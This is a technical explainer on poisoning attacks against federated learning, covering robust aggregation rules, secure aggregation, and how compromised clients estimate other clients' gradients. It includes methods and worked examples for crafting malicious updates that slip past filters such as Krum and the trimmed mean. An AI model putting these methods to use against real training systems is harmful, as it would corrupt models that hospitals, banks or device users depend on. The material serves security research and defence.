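# Estimating other clients' updates in federated learning when an attacker cannot see them

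## What can a compromised client see, and what is hidden from it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, or client, uses its own data to compute an update, which is a correction to the shared model, and sends it to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends the improved model back out. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, possibly billions of them. Google trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that want a common model but cannot pool their records.

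Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check directly whether a client computed its update honestly, and an attacker who controls some clients can send updates that make the model worse. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, call this untargeted poisoning when the aim is low accuracy on any test input. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the example of a firm that ruins a competitor's model. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on chosen inputs and high accuracy on the rest. A backdoor, for example, makes the model fail only on inputs that carry a particular trigger. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, define the two types in nearly the same way, but also count attacks that keep training from converging as untargeted.

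Servers can discard or reduce the influence of updates that look different from the others, so a harmful update has to resemble the honest ones. The attacker usually cannot see those, so it has to estimate them from what its own clients can see.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues break into five steps. The server first selects *n* clients; a phone might be eligible only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. It then broadcasts the current model weights $w_t$ and a training program to them. Each client *i* runs the program on its own data. In the simplest case it draws a random batch $B_i$ and computes one gradient, $g_i = \nabla F(w_t, B_i)$, a vector with one entry per model parameter that gives the rate at which the error on the batch rises as that parameter grows. The clients upload their gradients, and the server combines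 them with an aggregation rule $A$. Finally it moves the model against the result:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, A(g_1, \dots, g_n)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

In some descriptions, clients upload whole models instead. Fang and colleagues write the client's step as $w_i = w_t - \eta g_i$ and have the server aggregate the $w_i$. This is equivalent for the rules they study, because the server has $w_t$ and can recover $g_i$. Clients may also take many steps before they upload, in which case the update is the total change in weights rather than a single gradient.

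### How the server combines the updates

The basic aggregation rule takes the mean of the clients' updates, and a single dishonest client can make that mean equal any vector $U$. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this. ("Byzantine" is the distributed-computing term for participants that may behave arbitrarily.) With $n$ clients, the dishonest one sends $nU$ minus the sum of everyone else's updates. The others' contributions cancel, so the mean is $U$.

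Robust rules limit this. The coordinate-wise median sorts the *n* values that the clients sent for each parameter and keeps the middle one. The trimmed mean drops the β largest and β smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest, with β at least equal to *m*, the number of compromised clients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) introduced both rules to this setting with guarantees on their error. When the function to be minimised is strongly convex and each client holds *N* data points, the error shrinks in proportion to $m/(n\sqrt{N}) + 1/\sqrt{nN}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best achievable order. Fang and colleagues object that a rate of this kind leaves out constant factors, which means that an error a hundred times larger satisfies the same formula.

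Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues propose, compares whole updates as points in space. For each update, the server finds the *n* − *m* − 2 nearest others and adds up the squared distances to them. It then adopts only the update with the lowest total. If the total covered all updates, two colluding clients could get a malicious update chosen. One would send a vector far away, shifting the centre of the whole set towards it, and the other would send a vector at the new centre, which would have the lowest total.

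An example with five clients, one of them compromised, shows how these rules behave. Suppose the four benign clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 for one parameter, and the fifth would have sent 1.1 if it were honest. The attacker wants to lower the result. The table gives the result for several values the attacker might send, with β = 1 for the trimmed mean and two neighbours for Krum.

| Value from the fifth client | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
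|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (honest) | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| −10 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

A value of −10 severely distorts the mean. It affects the median and the trimmed mean exactly as much as 0.6 does, because once a value lies below every benign one, its size no longer enters the calculation. Under Krum, a malicious value of 0.8 has a score of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, lower than the best benign score of 0.08 (for 1.0), so the server adopts the malicious value outright. The same happens with any value strictly between 0.7 and 0.9. A malicious value of 0.6 is not chosen, but it lowers the score of the nearby 0.7 enough to get that value chosen. A value of −10 has no influence on the choice among the other values.

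Multi-Krum builds on Krum. It selects an update by Krum, removes it from the pool, and repeats this until it has *c* updates, which it then averages. Here *n* − *c* must exceed 2*m* + 2. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) gives a shorter version that scores all updates once and averages the *c* lowest. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for the repeated version and left the one-pass version open. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They say people often prefer it to Krum in practice because it performs better.

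Bulyan addresses a weakness that *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) identified in distance-based rules. Distance combines small differences across all *d* model parameters. If benign updates differ from the mean by about one standard deviation in each parameter, their distance from it is about √*d* standard deviations, and an attacker can match that distance while placing the entire difference in one parameter. In a model with a million parameters, that parameter could be off by a thousand standard deviations. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select at most *n* − 2*m* updates, then, for each parameter, averages only the selected values nearest their median. It requires *n* ≥ 4*m* + 3, so five clients are too few to tolerate even one compromised client. With 100 clients, it can tolerate 24 compromised ones, while Krum's condition, *n* > 2*m* + 2, allows 48.

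### Why the attacker needs to know where honest updates lie

An attacker can manipulate the mean almost as well without seeing the benign values. To make the mean of the five numbers exactly −2, it must know that the benign values add up to 4.5 and send −14.5. If it guesses 4.4, it sends −14.4 and the mean is −1.98. If it doesn't need to hit an exact value, it could send −1,000 without guessing the sum.

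A filter changes this, because an attacker who does not know that the benign values run from 0.7 to 1.6 cannot tell that 0.8 gets past Krum and −10 does not. Against the trimmed mean, the attack loses part of its effect if the attacker places the bottom of the range too high. A very low number would avoid that loss, but Fang and colleagues reject this naive strategy because the server may easily detect such outliers. They show that when the attacker sees all the benign values, any values beyond the benign extreme do the maximum damage to a trimmed mean, and they keep theirs close to the extreme only to avoid detection.

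The same dependence holds in many dimensions. Write *V* for the expected squared distance of one benign gradient from the benign mean, summed over all coordinates. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output lies within $K\sqrt{V}$ of the true gradient, where

$$K = \sqrt{2\left(n - m + \frac{m(n-m-2) + m^2(n-m-1)}{n-2m-2}\right)}$$

The guarantee holds only while $K\sqrt{V}$ is smaller than the length of the true gradient. For 100 clients with 20 compromised, *K* is about 36, which leaves the attacker a lot of room. Larger batches reduce $K\sqrt{V}$, because √*V* is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The more the benign gradients scatter, the further a malicious one can stray, so the attacker wants to know their spread as well as their centre. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) measures how far the attacker can move in standard deviations of the clients'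 parameters.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr generalize this idea into a method. The attacker first computes a benign reference, which estimates the benign aggregate the server would have computed without the attack. It then picks a harmful direction, such as the opposite of the reference, and moves the reference as far that way as it can while the filter still accepts the result. Any error in the reference carries over into the later steps.

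### What the attacker holds and what it lacks

According to Fang and colleagues, an attacker who takes over a client gets its code, training data and local model. Raj P V and colleagues add control over local training, including the loss function, learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. The attacker can therefore run the unaltered training program on clean data and obtain one honest gradient per compromised client before deciding what to send. The attacker can also enroll fake clients instead of compromising genuine ones. A fake client has only the data the attacker supplies, so its gradients are informative only to the extent that this data resembles the other clients' data.

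The attacker also receives the global model. Two consecutive broadcasts differ by $\eta$ times the aggregate, so a client that receives both learns the earlier round's aggregate, but not the individual updates that went into it.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume that the attacker sees the broadcast in every round. That assumption is safe in the cross-silo setting, where every client takes part in every round, but less safe for phones. Avent and colleagues put a typical round at 50 to 5,000 devices, from a population of a million or more, and expect each device to participate only once in a training task. The attacker then sees the broadcast only in rounds that include at least one compromised device. If it controls 1% of devices and the server samples 100 at random, that happens in about 63% of rounds; with 500 sampled, it happens in about 99%. An attacker with few phones therefore has gaps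 in its record of the global model and, in most rounds, very few honest gradients to work with.

A compromised client cannot see other clients' data or updates. It may not know the aggregation rule either, although Fang and colleagues point out that a service provider might publish the rule to win users' trust. They describe the attacker's knowledge along these two dimensions. An attacker with full knowledge has the training data and local model of every client, while one with partial knowledge has only those of the compromised clients. In either case, the attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule.

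Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cross the same two dimensions and name the four results:

| Adversary | Sees benign updates | Knows the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | yes | yes |
| agr-only | no | yes |
| updates-only | yes | no |
| agnostic | no | no |

The agr-only adversary computes gradients from clean data on its own clients and uses them in place of the benign updates it cannot see. The agnostic adversary is the weakest of the four and probably most resembles an outsider who has taken over a few phones.

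Both papers acknowledge that the powerful attacker is unrealistic. Fang and colleagues say that full knowledge has "limited applicability in practice" and use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that the agr-updates adversary has "limited practical significance", but that it lets a service provider test its aggregation rule against the worst case. Their updates-only adversary gives a similar upper bound for attacks that do not rely on the rule. Blanchard and colleagues had earlier assumed that attackers could see all the other clients' vectors. This assumption suits a proof of robustness, because a guarantee against an attacker who sees everything also covers one who sees less, but it is a poor choice for predicting what an attack will do in a deployed system.

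The papers disagree about how much it matters whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule. In Fang and colleagues' work, an attacker who doesn't know the rule crafts updates against an assumed one, and they report that these updates transfer to other rules to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that those attacks have no noticeable impact without knowledge of the rule. The two groups tested on different data, which may explain part of the disagreement. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr observe that the earlier attacks work on Fang and colleagues' synthetic heterogeneous datasets but do poorly elsewhere.

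In other respects these threat models favour the defender. Both papers limit the attacker to fewer than half of the clients, because no robust rule works when most clients are malicious. Fang and colleagues also assume the server knows *m* exactly and sets β to match, which a real server could not count on.

### What keeps updates confidential

The training procedure itself does not hide one client's upload from another. Avent and colleagues describe a hub-and-spoke network, in which clients communicate with the server and not with each other. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) notes that phones generally cannot open direct channels to other phones. A compromised client would therefore have to intercept uploads on their way to the server, and whether it could read them depends on encryption.

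According to *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can learn the benign updates if uploads travel unencrypted or if all clients encrypt with one shared secret key. A shared key protects only against outsiders, since every compromised client holds a copy. Giving each client a separate key may shut the attacker out. Zheng and colleagues argue that managing so many keys is difficult and expensive, and they evaluate their defence mainly against an attacker who does see benign updates. They seem to overstate the burden of managing keys, since TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, negotiates fresh keys for every connection without distributing them to clients beforehand.

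The FedReview defence can reveal benign updates to an attacker. The server sends each round's updates to a random group of other clients, who test them on their own data and rank them. Any compromised client in that group therefore receives the benign updates. If a fifth of the clients are compromised and the server draws ten reviewers, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 89%. The updates arrive too late to use in the same round, but they give the attacker real examples of what it could otherwise only approximate from its own gradients.

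Secure aggregation goes further than encrypted channels, because it hides individual updates from the server as well. The reason is privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that someone who inspects an update to a text-prediction model can sometimes learn individual words that the user typed. In their protocol every pair of clients agrees on a random number for each coordinate. One of the two adds it to its update, the other subtracts it, and all arithmetic wraps around at some modulus. Take three clients with values 4, 7 and 2, a modulus of 100, and pairwise masks of 30 (first and second client), 55 (first and third) and 81 (second and third). The clients send

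- 4 + 30 + 55 = 89,
- 7 − 30 + 81 = 58,
- 2 − 55 − 81 = −134, which wraps to 66.

Each number on its own looks random. Their sum is 213, which wraps to 13, the correct total of 4 + 7 + 2. The full protocol also handles clients that drop out mid-round. With 1,024 users and updates of about a million entries, it transmits 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected. Flower, a framework for building federated systems, offers two ready-to-use protocols of this family, described in its *Secure Aggregation Protocols* documentation.

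Secure aggregation also prevents an attacker who controls clients from learning other clients' updates by intercepting their uploads, because a masked upload reveals nothing on its own. A compromised client knows the masks it shares with its partners, but a benign client's update stays hidden as long as it also shares a mask with at least one other benign client. The aggregate remains visible because every client receives the global model. Secure aggregation makes some defenses harder to use, since a server that receives only a sum cannot compute the distances Krum needs or sort values for a median, unless it adopts a special design such as *ByzSecAgg*, which combines secure aggregation with Multi-Krum.

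Some attacks assume that these protections are absent. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, places the attacker within radio range of the benign devices, where it can overhear the local models they upload. The attacker needs no training data. It represents the overheard models as a graph whose links record how they correlate, and trains a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and rebuilds it. It then uses the rebuilt graph to generate a malicious model that raises the training loss but still correlates with the benign models in the usual way, and is close enough to them to pass a distance check. On three standard image datasets, accuracy at the users' devices fell below 50%.

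This attacker is nearly the opposite of the one with partial knowledge, who has data but cannot intercept other clients' models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that cryptography can prevent eavesdropping "to some extent" and that devices might send their models over TLS, but they cite work on deciphering encrypted messages from limited initial data. Eavesdropping on a TLS connection yields ciphertext, and correlations between ciphertexts don't reveal correlations between models. The attack is therefore a threat where devices upload their models unencrypted or share a key. Even then, the attacker has to intercept the benign models, train on them and submit its own model before the server closes the round.

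## How well can a few clients' gradients stand in for the rest?

The attacker's own honest gradients are a sample of what all the clients would send, so the attacker uses them to estimate the rest. *A Little Is Enough* argues that an attacker who controls "a representative portion of the workers" can estimate the mean and standard deviation across all clients from those workers' data alone.

The easiest case to analyse is when the gradients are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Given the current model, each client's gradient is then a separate draw from one distribution, with mean $\mu$ (the true gradient) and expected squared distance *V* from that mean. This is realistic when one organisation shuffles its data and distributes it among its own machines, which is the setting *A Little Is Enough* considers. The paper notes that the assumption fails in federated learning when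 clients have their own private data, so the i.i.d. results are closer to a best case for the attacker. The error formulas come from standard sampling theory, and the numbers are calculated from those formulas rather than measured.

### The mean

Let $\bar g_m$ be the average of the attacker's *m* own honest gradients, $\bar g_{rest}$ the average of the other *n* − *m*, and $\bar g_n$ the average of all *n*, which is the benign aggregate if the server uses the mean. Since $\bar g_n$ is a weighted average of the other two,

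$$\bar g_m - \bar g_n = \frac{n-m}{n}\left(\bar g_m - \bar g_{rest}\right)$$

The two averages on the right have no clients in common, so their variances add up:

$$E\|\bar g_m - \bar g_{rest}\|^2 = V\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n-m}\right)$$

Multiplying by $((n-m)/n)^2$ gives the error against the average of all clients:

$$E\|\bar g_m - \bar g_n\|^2 = V\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

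When 10 of 50 clients are compromised, the root-mean-square error is 0.35√*V* for estimating the average gradient of the other 40 and 0.28√*V* for the average of all 50. The second error is smaller because the attacker already knows a fifth of the gradients in that average.

The second error matters directly to an attacker who wants the mean to equal an exact target, because this requires knowing the sum of the benign models. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021) replaces that unknown sum with a scaled-up sum of the compromised clients' own models. If a fifth of the clients are compromised and all clients have equal weights, the scaling factor is 4 and the global model misses the target by 0.28√*V*, where *V* measures the scatter of the local models.

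These errors are small compared with the distances between benign gradients. A single benign gradient is typically √*V* from the true gradient, while the average of ten is 0.32√*V* away. The expected squared distance between two benign gradients is 2*V*, but between a benign gradient and the attacker's average it is only 1.1*V*. Even a rough estimate is therefore closer to the centre of the benign gradients than any one of them is. The attacker's average is a worse guide to the server's output if the server uses Krum, which outputs one client's gradient instead of an average. Unless Krum picks a compromised client, the attacker's average will be about √*V* from that output, however many clients went into it.

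The attacker can also use compromised clients that the server didn't select. Once a selected one receives the global model, it can pass the model on to the others, and each can compute a gradient on its own data. If 1% of a million phones are compromised and the server samples 100 per round, it typically selects one compromised phone, but the attacker could have up to 10,000 gradients. With all 10,000, its estimate of the true gradient would be off by only 0.01√*V*. The server's average of 100 clients is off by 0.1√*V*, and since that sampling noise is unpredictable, the attacker can't get closer than about 0.1√*V* to that round's benign aggregate. In practice, the attacker can only use phones that are awake and finish before the round closes.

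### Direction and sign

Many attacks push against the direction of the benign aggregate, so the angle of the estimate can matter more than its distance. In a model with many parameters, the sampling error is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. The squared length of the attacker's average is then about $\|\mu\|^2 + V/m$, of which only $\|\mu\|^2$ lies along the true direction. With $\rho = \|\mu\|^2 / V$, this gives

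$$\cos(\bar g_m, \mu) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(m\rho)}}$$

For ρ = 0.1, the cosine is 0.30 with one compromised client and 0.71 with ten. With ten, the cosine between the attacker's average and the average of all 50 clients is a little higher, about 0.77, because the 50 include the attacker's ten. The cosine between the attacker's average and the average of the other 40 clients is 0.63.

ρ is closely related to a quantity that people already measure to choose batch sizes. The gradient noise scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If each client computes its gradient on *b* examples, ρ equals *b* divided by the noise scale. The attacker reaches a cosine of 0.71 when its clients together process as many examples as the noise scale, for instance ten clients with 32 examples each when the noise scale is 320.

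*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) estimates the noise scale of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, by comparing squared gradient lengths at batch sizes of 1 and 64, averaged over 4,096 batches. Noise makes gradients longer, and larger batches are less noisy, so the difference in squared length can be used to calculate the variance. An attacker could use the same method on its own clients. The average squared length of their individual gradients estimates $\|\mu\|^2 + V$, and the squared length of their mean gradient estimates $\|\mu\|^2 + V/m$. The attacker can then solve for *V* and ρ, and so learn roughly how far off its estimate is without seeing any benign updates.

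Some attacks need to know only whether each parameter would rise or fall without the attack. Fang and colleagues estimate this direction by checking whether the parameter's average across the compromised clients' local models is above or below its value in the global model those clients received. If ρ = 0.1 and all parameters are alike, a parameter's true gradient is 0.32 standard deviations from zero. If the gradients are also roughly Gaussian, one client gets the direction right 62% of the time, and the average of ten clients does so 84% of the time.

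Where the true gradient is zero, the attacker still does better than a coin toss at matching the sign of the all-client average. The correlation between its average and that one is $\sqrt{m/n}$, and two Gaussian variables with correlation *r* agree in sign with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With *m*/*n* = 0.2, the probability of sign agreement is 65%. It would be 50% if the average included only the benign clients, so the extra 15 points come entirely from including the attacker's own clients. A high rate of sign agreement is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has learned anything about the benign clients.

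### How similar are real updates?

The cosine between two clients' gradients is about ρ/(1 + ρ), so if *c* is the average cosine between pairs of clients, ρ is about *c*/(1 − *c*). Several papers report similarities between honest clients, which can be used to estimate ρ.

Some of these come from language-model training where several copies of a model, called replicas, train separately and only occasionally exchange updates. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the cosine between replicas' updates starts at about 0.1, is close to 0 for most of training and ends at about −0.1. A cosine of 0.1 between updates gives ρ = 0.11, and an estimate from ten compromised clients would then have a cosine of 0.73 with the true update. If the cosine between updates were 0.01, the estimate would have a cosine of only 0.30 with the true update. The similarity between updates also falls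 as models get larger, so this kind of estimate should be worse for them.

The negative values don't fit the i.i.d. model, since independent draws around a common mean can't point away from each other on average. They arise possibly because each replica has its own fixed share of the data. Late in training, the shared model may have learned most of what the shares have in common, leaving gradients that point in different directions and roughly cancel.

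Clients in cross-device learning also seem to have little in common. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) found in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* that client updates are nearly orthogonal under FedAvg, where clients take many local steps before uploading. The updates are further from orthogonal under FedSGD, where each client sends one gradient. Part of this difference may arise because the paper's version of FedSGD computes the gradient on all of a client's data, which removes minibatch noise.

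However, more local training can also make updates more alike. *DiLoCo* (2023) compared 250, 500 and 1,000 local steps with eight replicas and found that updates were more similar when the replicas took more local steps between communications. With heterogeneous data, going from four replicas to eight made the updates less similar. How much an attacker can learn from a sample of clients can therefore depend on the training schedule, which the attacker does not set.

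None of these figures compares an attacker's estimate with the aggregate it is meant to estimate, and a limited search of the literature found no direct measurement of the cosine or distance between them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, write that the quality of an average over compromised clients depends on how many there are and on their data. They compare this average with references built from past global models, but they measure the damage the resulting attacks do rather than the accuracy of the estimates. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, measured cosines between pairs of benign updates, which are only indirect evidence about ρ.

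Experiments often don't address this question because they let the attacker see every client's update. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes attacks of this family as eavesdropping on benign updates to get their mean and standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues criticise the attack in *A Little Is Enough* for requiring complete knowledge of all clients' updates, although the original algorithm takes only the compromised clients' parameters as input. The missing comparison, between the attacker's estimate and the other clients' actual updates, would be easy to make because anyone who simulates these attacks has both in memory.

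### The spread

Some attacks also need the standard deviation of each parameter across clients, to judge how far they can move it. For Gaussian values, a standard deviation estimated from *m* clients has a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(m-1)}}$$

That is 35% with five clients and 16% with 20. A single client gives no estimate, because it has nothing to compare itself with.

The table lists the four errors for *n* = 50. The cosine assumes ρ = 0.1, and the last column is for a parameter whose true gradient is zero.

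| Compromised clients | Error of the mean against all clients, in √*V* | Cosine with true gradient | Relative error of a standard deviation | Sign agreement with all-client average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | no estimate | 55% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 35% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 24% | 65% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 16% | 72% |

*A Little Is Enough* leaves only a small margin for this error. It calculates that an attacker controlling 24 of 50 clients could shift each parameter by 1.75 standard deviations, then limits its experiments to 1.5 to allow for inaccurate estimates. In those experiments, the attacker controls 12 of 51 clients. With 12 clients, the estimated standard deviation is off by about 21% and the estimated mean by about 0.29 of a standard deviation. Together, these errors would raise an intended shift of 1.5 above 1.75 in more than a quarter of the parameters.

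The total spread *V* is much easier to estimate than the spread of any one parameter, because errors in different parameters partly cancel. If the gradient noise is equivalent to independent noise of equal size in 1,000 directions, five clients' gradients are enough to estimate *V* to within about 2%. With only two clients, half the squared distance between their gradients is a usable estimate. An attacker therefore has an easier task against a filter that measures distances between whole updates, such as Krum, than against a rule that sorts each parameter separately.

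### Are gradients Gaussian?

The formula for the mean holds for any independent gradients with finite variance, but the formulas for the spread and the sign require the gradients to be at least roughly Gaussian. If a parameter's values follow a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from 20 clients rises from 16% to about 25%. Fang and colleagues assume Gaussian parameters in their partial-knowledge attack but concede that this may not be accurate.

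The usual argument for modelling minibatch gradients as Gaussian is that each one is an average over examples, and averages tend towards a Gaussian. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows this for one randomly chosen weight in the output layer of an image classifier. The distribution of that weight's gradient has two peaks across single images, but one peak and only a slight skew when the gradient is averaged over 30 images.

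One weight is little evidence, and Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. They took the noise from 1,000 minibatches at regular points in training, projected it onto 1,000 random directions and ran two standard tests for Gaussianity. On several image models, noise from batches of 32, the size Fang and colleagues mostly use, was never Gaussian. At 256 it was Gaussian only early in training, and at 4,096 it was Gaussian throughout. The results at larger batch sizes may not hold for individual parameters, which matter to an attacker who estimates each parameter separately. A random direction mixes very many parameters, and such mixtures tend towards a Gaussian even when the noise in each parameter is not Gaussian.

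In 2019, Simsekli and colleagues argued that gradient noise has infinite variance. If so, *V* does not exist and the error formulas fail. The tail index measures how heavy the noise's tails are. It is 2 for a Gaussian, and any lower value means infinite variance. With an index *p* between 1 and 2, the error of an average of *m* clients shrinks in proportion to $m^{-(1-1/p)}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$. Averaging ten clients then reduces the error to 46% of a single client's when *p* = 1.5 and to 68% when *p* = 1.2, compared with 32% when the variance is finite.

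Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) reply in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* that the variance is finite if the data have finite fourth moments, as any finite dataset does. They attribute the heavy tails to batches that are too small for averaging to take effect. Panigrahi and colleagues add that the estimator behind the infinite-variance claim treats the parameters as independent and identically distributed, which they are not.

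Papers on language models still find heavy tails, however. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) finds them in a small GPT model, and *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports noise consistent with an index of about 1.5 in experiments with batches of 512 sequences. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimates an index between 1.18 and 1.27 for one type of layer in a model with 287 million parameters. That paper pools all the parameters in a matrix, and a pool of Gaussian values with very different variances can look heavy-tailed even when no single parameter is. These results are a good reason to distrust Gaussian estimates of extreme values in language models. They are weaker evidence that averaging over clients fails, because whether it fails depends on how each parameter varies from client to client.

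### When the compromised clients are not typical

Hospitals have different patients and phone users write about different things, so in practice each client's gradient has its own mean. *V* is then the sum of a within-client part, *W*, which comes from the random choice of minibatch, and a between-client part, *B*, which comes from differences in the data. If the attacker's clients are a random sample of all clients, the formulas for the mean still hold within a round, with *V* = *W* + *B*. The larger *V* makes the estimate worse. Minibatch noise changes every round, but the error from *B* tends to persist because a client with unusual data has a gradient that differs from the average in much the same way each time.

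Heterogeneity can make even a large sample of updates hard to summarise. Li, Ngai and Voigt report that some robust aggregation rules fail on heterogeneous data even when no clients are malicious and the server sees every update. An attacker who sees only a tenth of those updates is unlikely to do better.

The benign gradients may also be lopsided. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the image dataset CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients and plots their gradients in six randomly chosen rounds. A dense group sits to one side of the overall average, though the plots use a nonlinear projection and so don't show how large the gap is. A small sample can miss the clients outside such a group. If 80% of clients send 0 for some parameter and 20% send 5, the average is 1, but five clients picked at random all send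 0 about a third of the time. The attacker would then estimate both the mean and the spread as zero. Separately, a dense group can make malicious updates harder for the server to detect.

Compromised clients are often not a random sample of all clients. An attacker might take over phones through an app popular in one country, or several hospitals that run the same software. Fang and colleagues simulate heterogeneity by dividing clients into as many groups as there are classes and sending half the examples of each class to one group. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the other half of each class is spread evenly over the other nine groups, and all the compromised clients are in two groups. Two classes then each make up 28% of the attacker's data, instead of 10%, and the other eight about 6% each. More compromised clients from the same two groups would reduce the random error but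 not this bias.

Fake clients have the problem in its purest form, because the attacker may have only one dataset to give them. Their gradients share whatever is peculiar to that dataset. If *r* is the correlation between the deviations of any two of the attacker's clients, their average is only as good as that of

$$m_{eff} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent clients. With *r* = 0.1, 20 clients are worth 6.9. With *r* = 0.5 they are worth 1.9, and no number of extra clients gets that above 2. Twenty fake clients that compute the full gradient on the same data are worth exactly one. They still give the attacker 20 votes in the aggregation, so adding fake clients can make an attack stronger without making it better informed. They also agree with each other too closely, and an attacker who takes their spread for that of the benign clients will underestimate it.

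### A single compromised client

An attacker with one client can improve its estimate by averaging gradients over many different minibatches. After *k* of them, the expected squared error against the true gradient falls from *V* = *W* + *B* to *B* + *W*/*k*, where *W* comes from minibatch noise and *B* from differences between clients. With a small dataset the minibatches overlap, but the average still approaches the client's full gradient. If minibatch noise makes up 80% of *V*, 20 minibatches cut the root error from √*V* to 0.49√*V*, slightly worse than five independent clients with one minibatch each would give. If differences between clients make up 80%, the same 20 minibatches reduce it only to 0.90√*V*.

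The client can use resampling to estimate its own minibatch noise, but not *B*. Its estimate would be 89% of the true standard deviation in the first example and 45% in the second. It also cannot tell which situation it is in, since both depend on data it has never seen.

*XFED* (2026) describes an attack in which compromised clients do not share information, so each has to estimate the spread of benign updates alone. Each client uses the distance between two consecutive global models as a stand-in, on the reasoning that the global model moves further when benign clients take larger steps. *XFED* does not claim that this distance equals the largest distance between benign updates.

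The substitute can still mislead, because it depends on the size of the true gradient as well as the spread. If the aggregation rule is the mean and the learning rate is divided out, the expected squared length of the step is *V*(ρ + 1/*n*) for i.i.d. gradients. With 50 clients, the step is about 0.35√*V* when ρ = 0.1 and 1.01√*V* when ρ = 1, so it almost triples while the spread stays the same. If all benign clients send the same long update, their spread is zero, but the global model still takes a long step.

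## How do attacks use an estimated mean and spread?

Once the attacker has estimated the benign mean and spread, it still has to turn them into an update. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes two well-known attacks in the same form. Every compromised client sends

$$\hat\mu + \zeta a$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean gradient, *a* is a harmful direction and ζ sets how far to go. In *A Little Is Enough*, *a* is made of the standard deviations of the parameters. In inner-product manipulation, it is the mean gradient reversed, so the attacker doesn't need the spread at all. Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean and median nearly fits the same form. It also measures distance in standard deviations, but uses the mean to decide separately for each parameter which way to push.

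### Hiding inside the spread

*A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), exploits the fact that benign clients disagree with each other, which a robust rule has to tolerate. The attacker computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter *j* across its own clients. All of them then upload the same vector, with entries

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The attack shifts every parameter in the same direction. The choice of direction makes little difference, and some later papers subtract $z\sigma_j$ instead of adding it. The shift has no particular relation to the true gradient. It does harm because it is repeated every round, while the noise in benign updates keeps changing sign and mostly cancels. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes this as a steady accumulation of errors.

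To choose *z*, the first version of the paper, a preprint, asks how far the attacker can go and still set the median. A majority of *n* clients is $\lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor$, so the attacker needs

$$s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$$

benign clients whose values lie even further out than its own. If the values are Gaussian, a share Φ(*z*) of them falls below $\mu + z\sigma$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The preprint takes the largest *z* for which

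$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n}$$

Its example has 24 compromised clients out of 50. A majority is 26, so *s* = 2, the right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, and *z* = 1.75.

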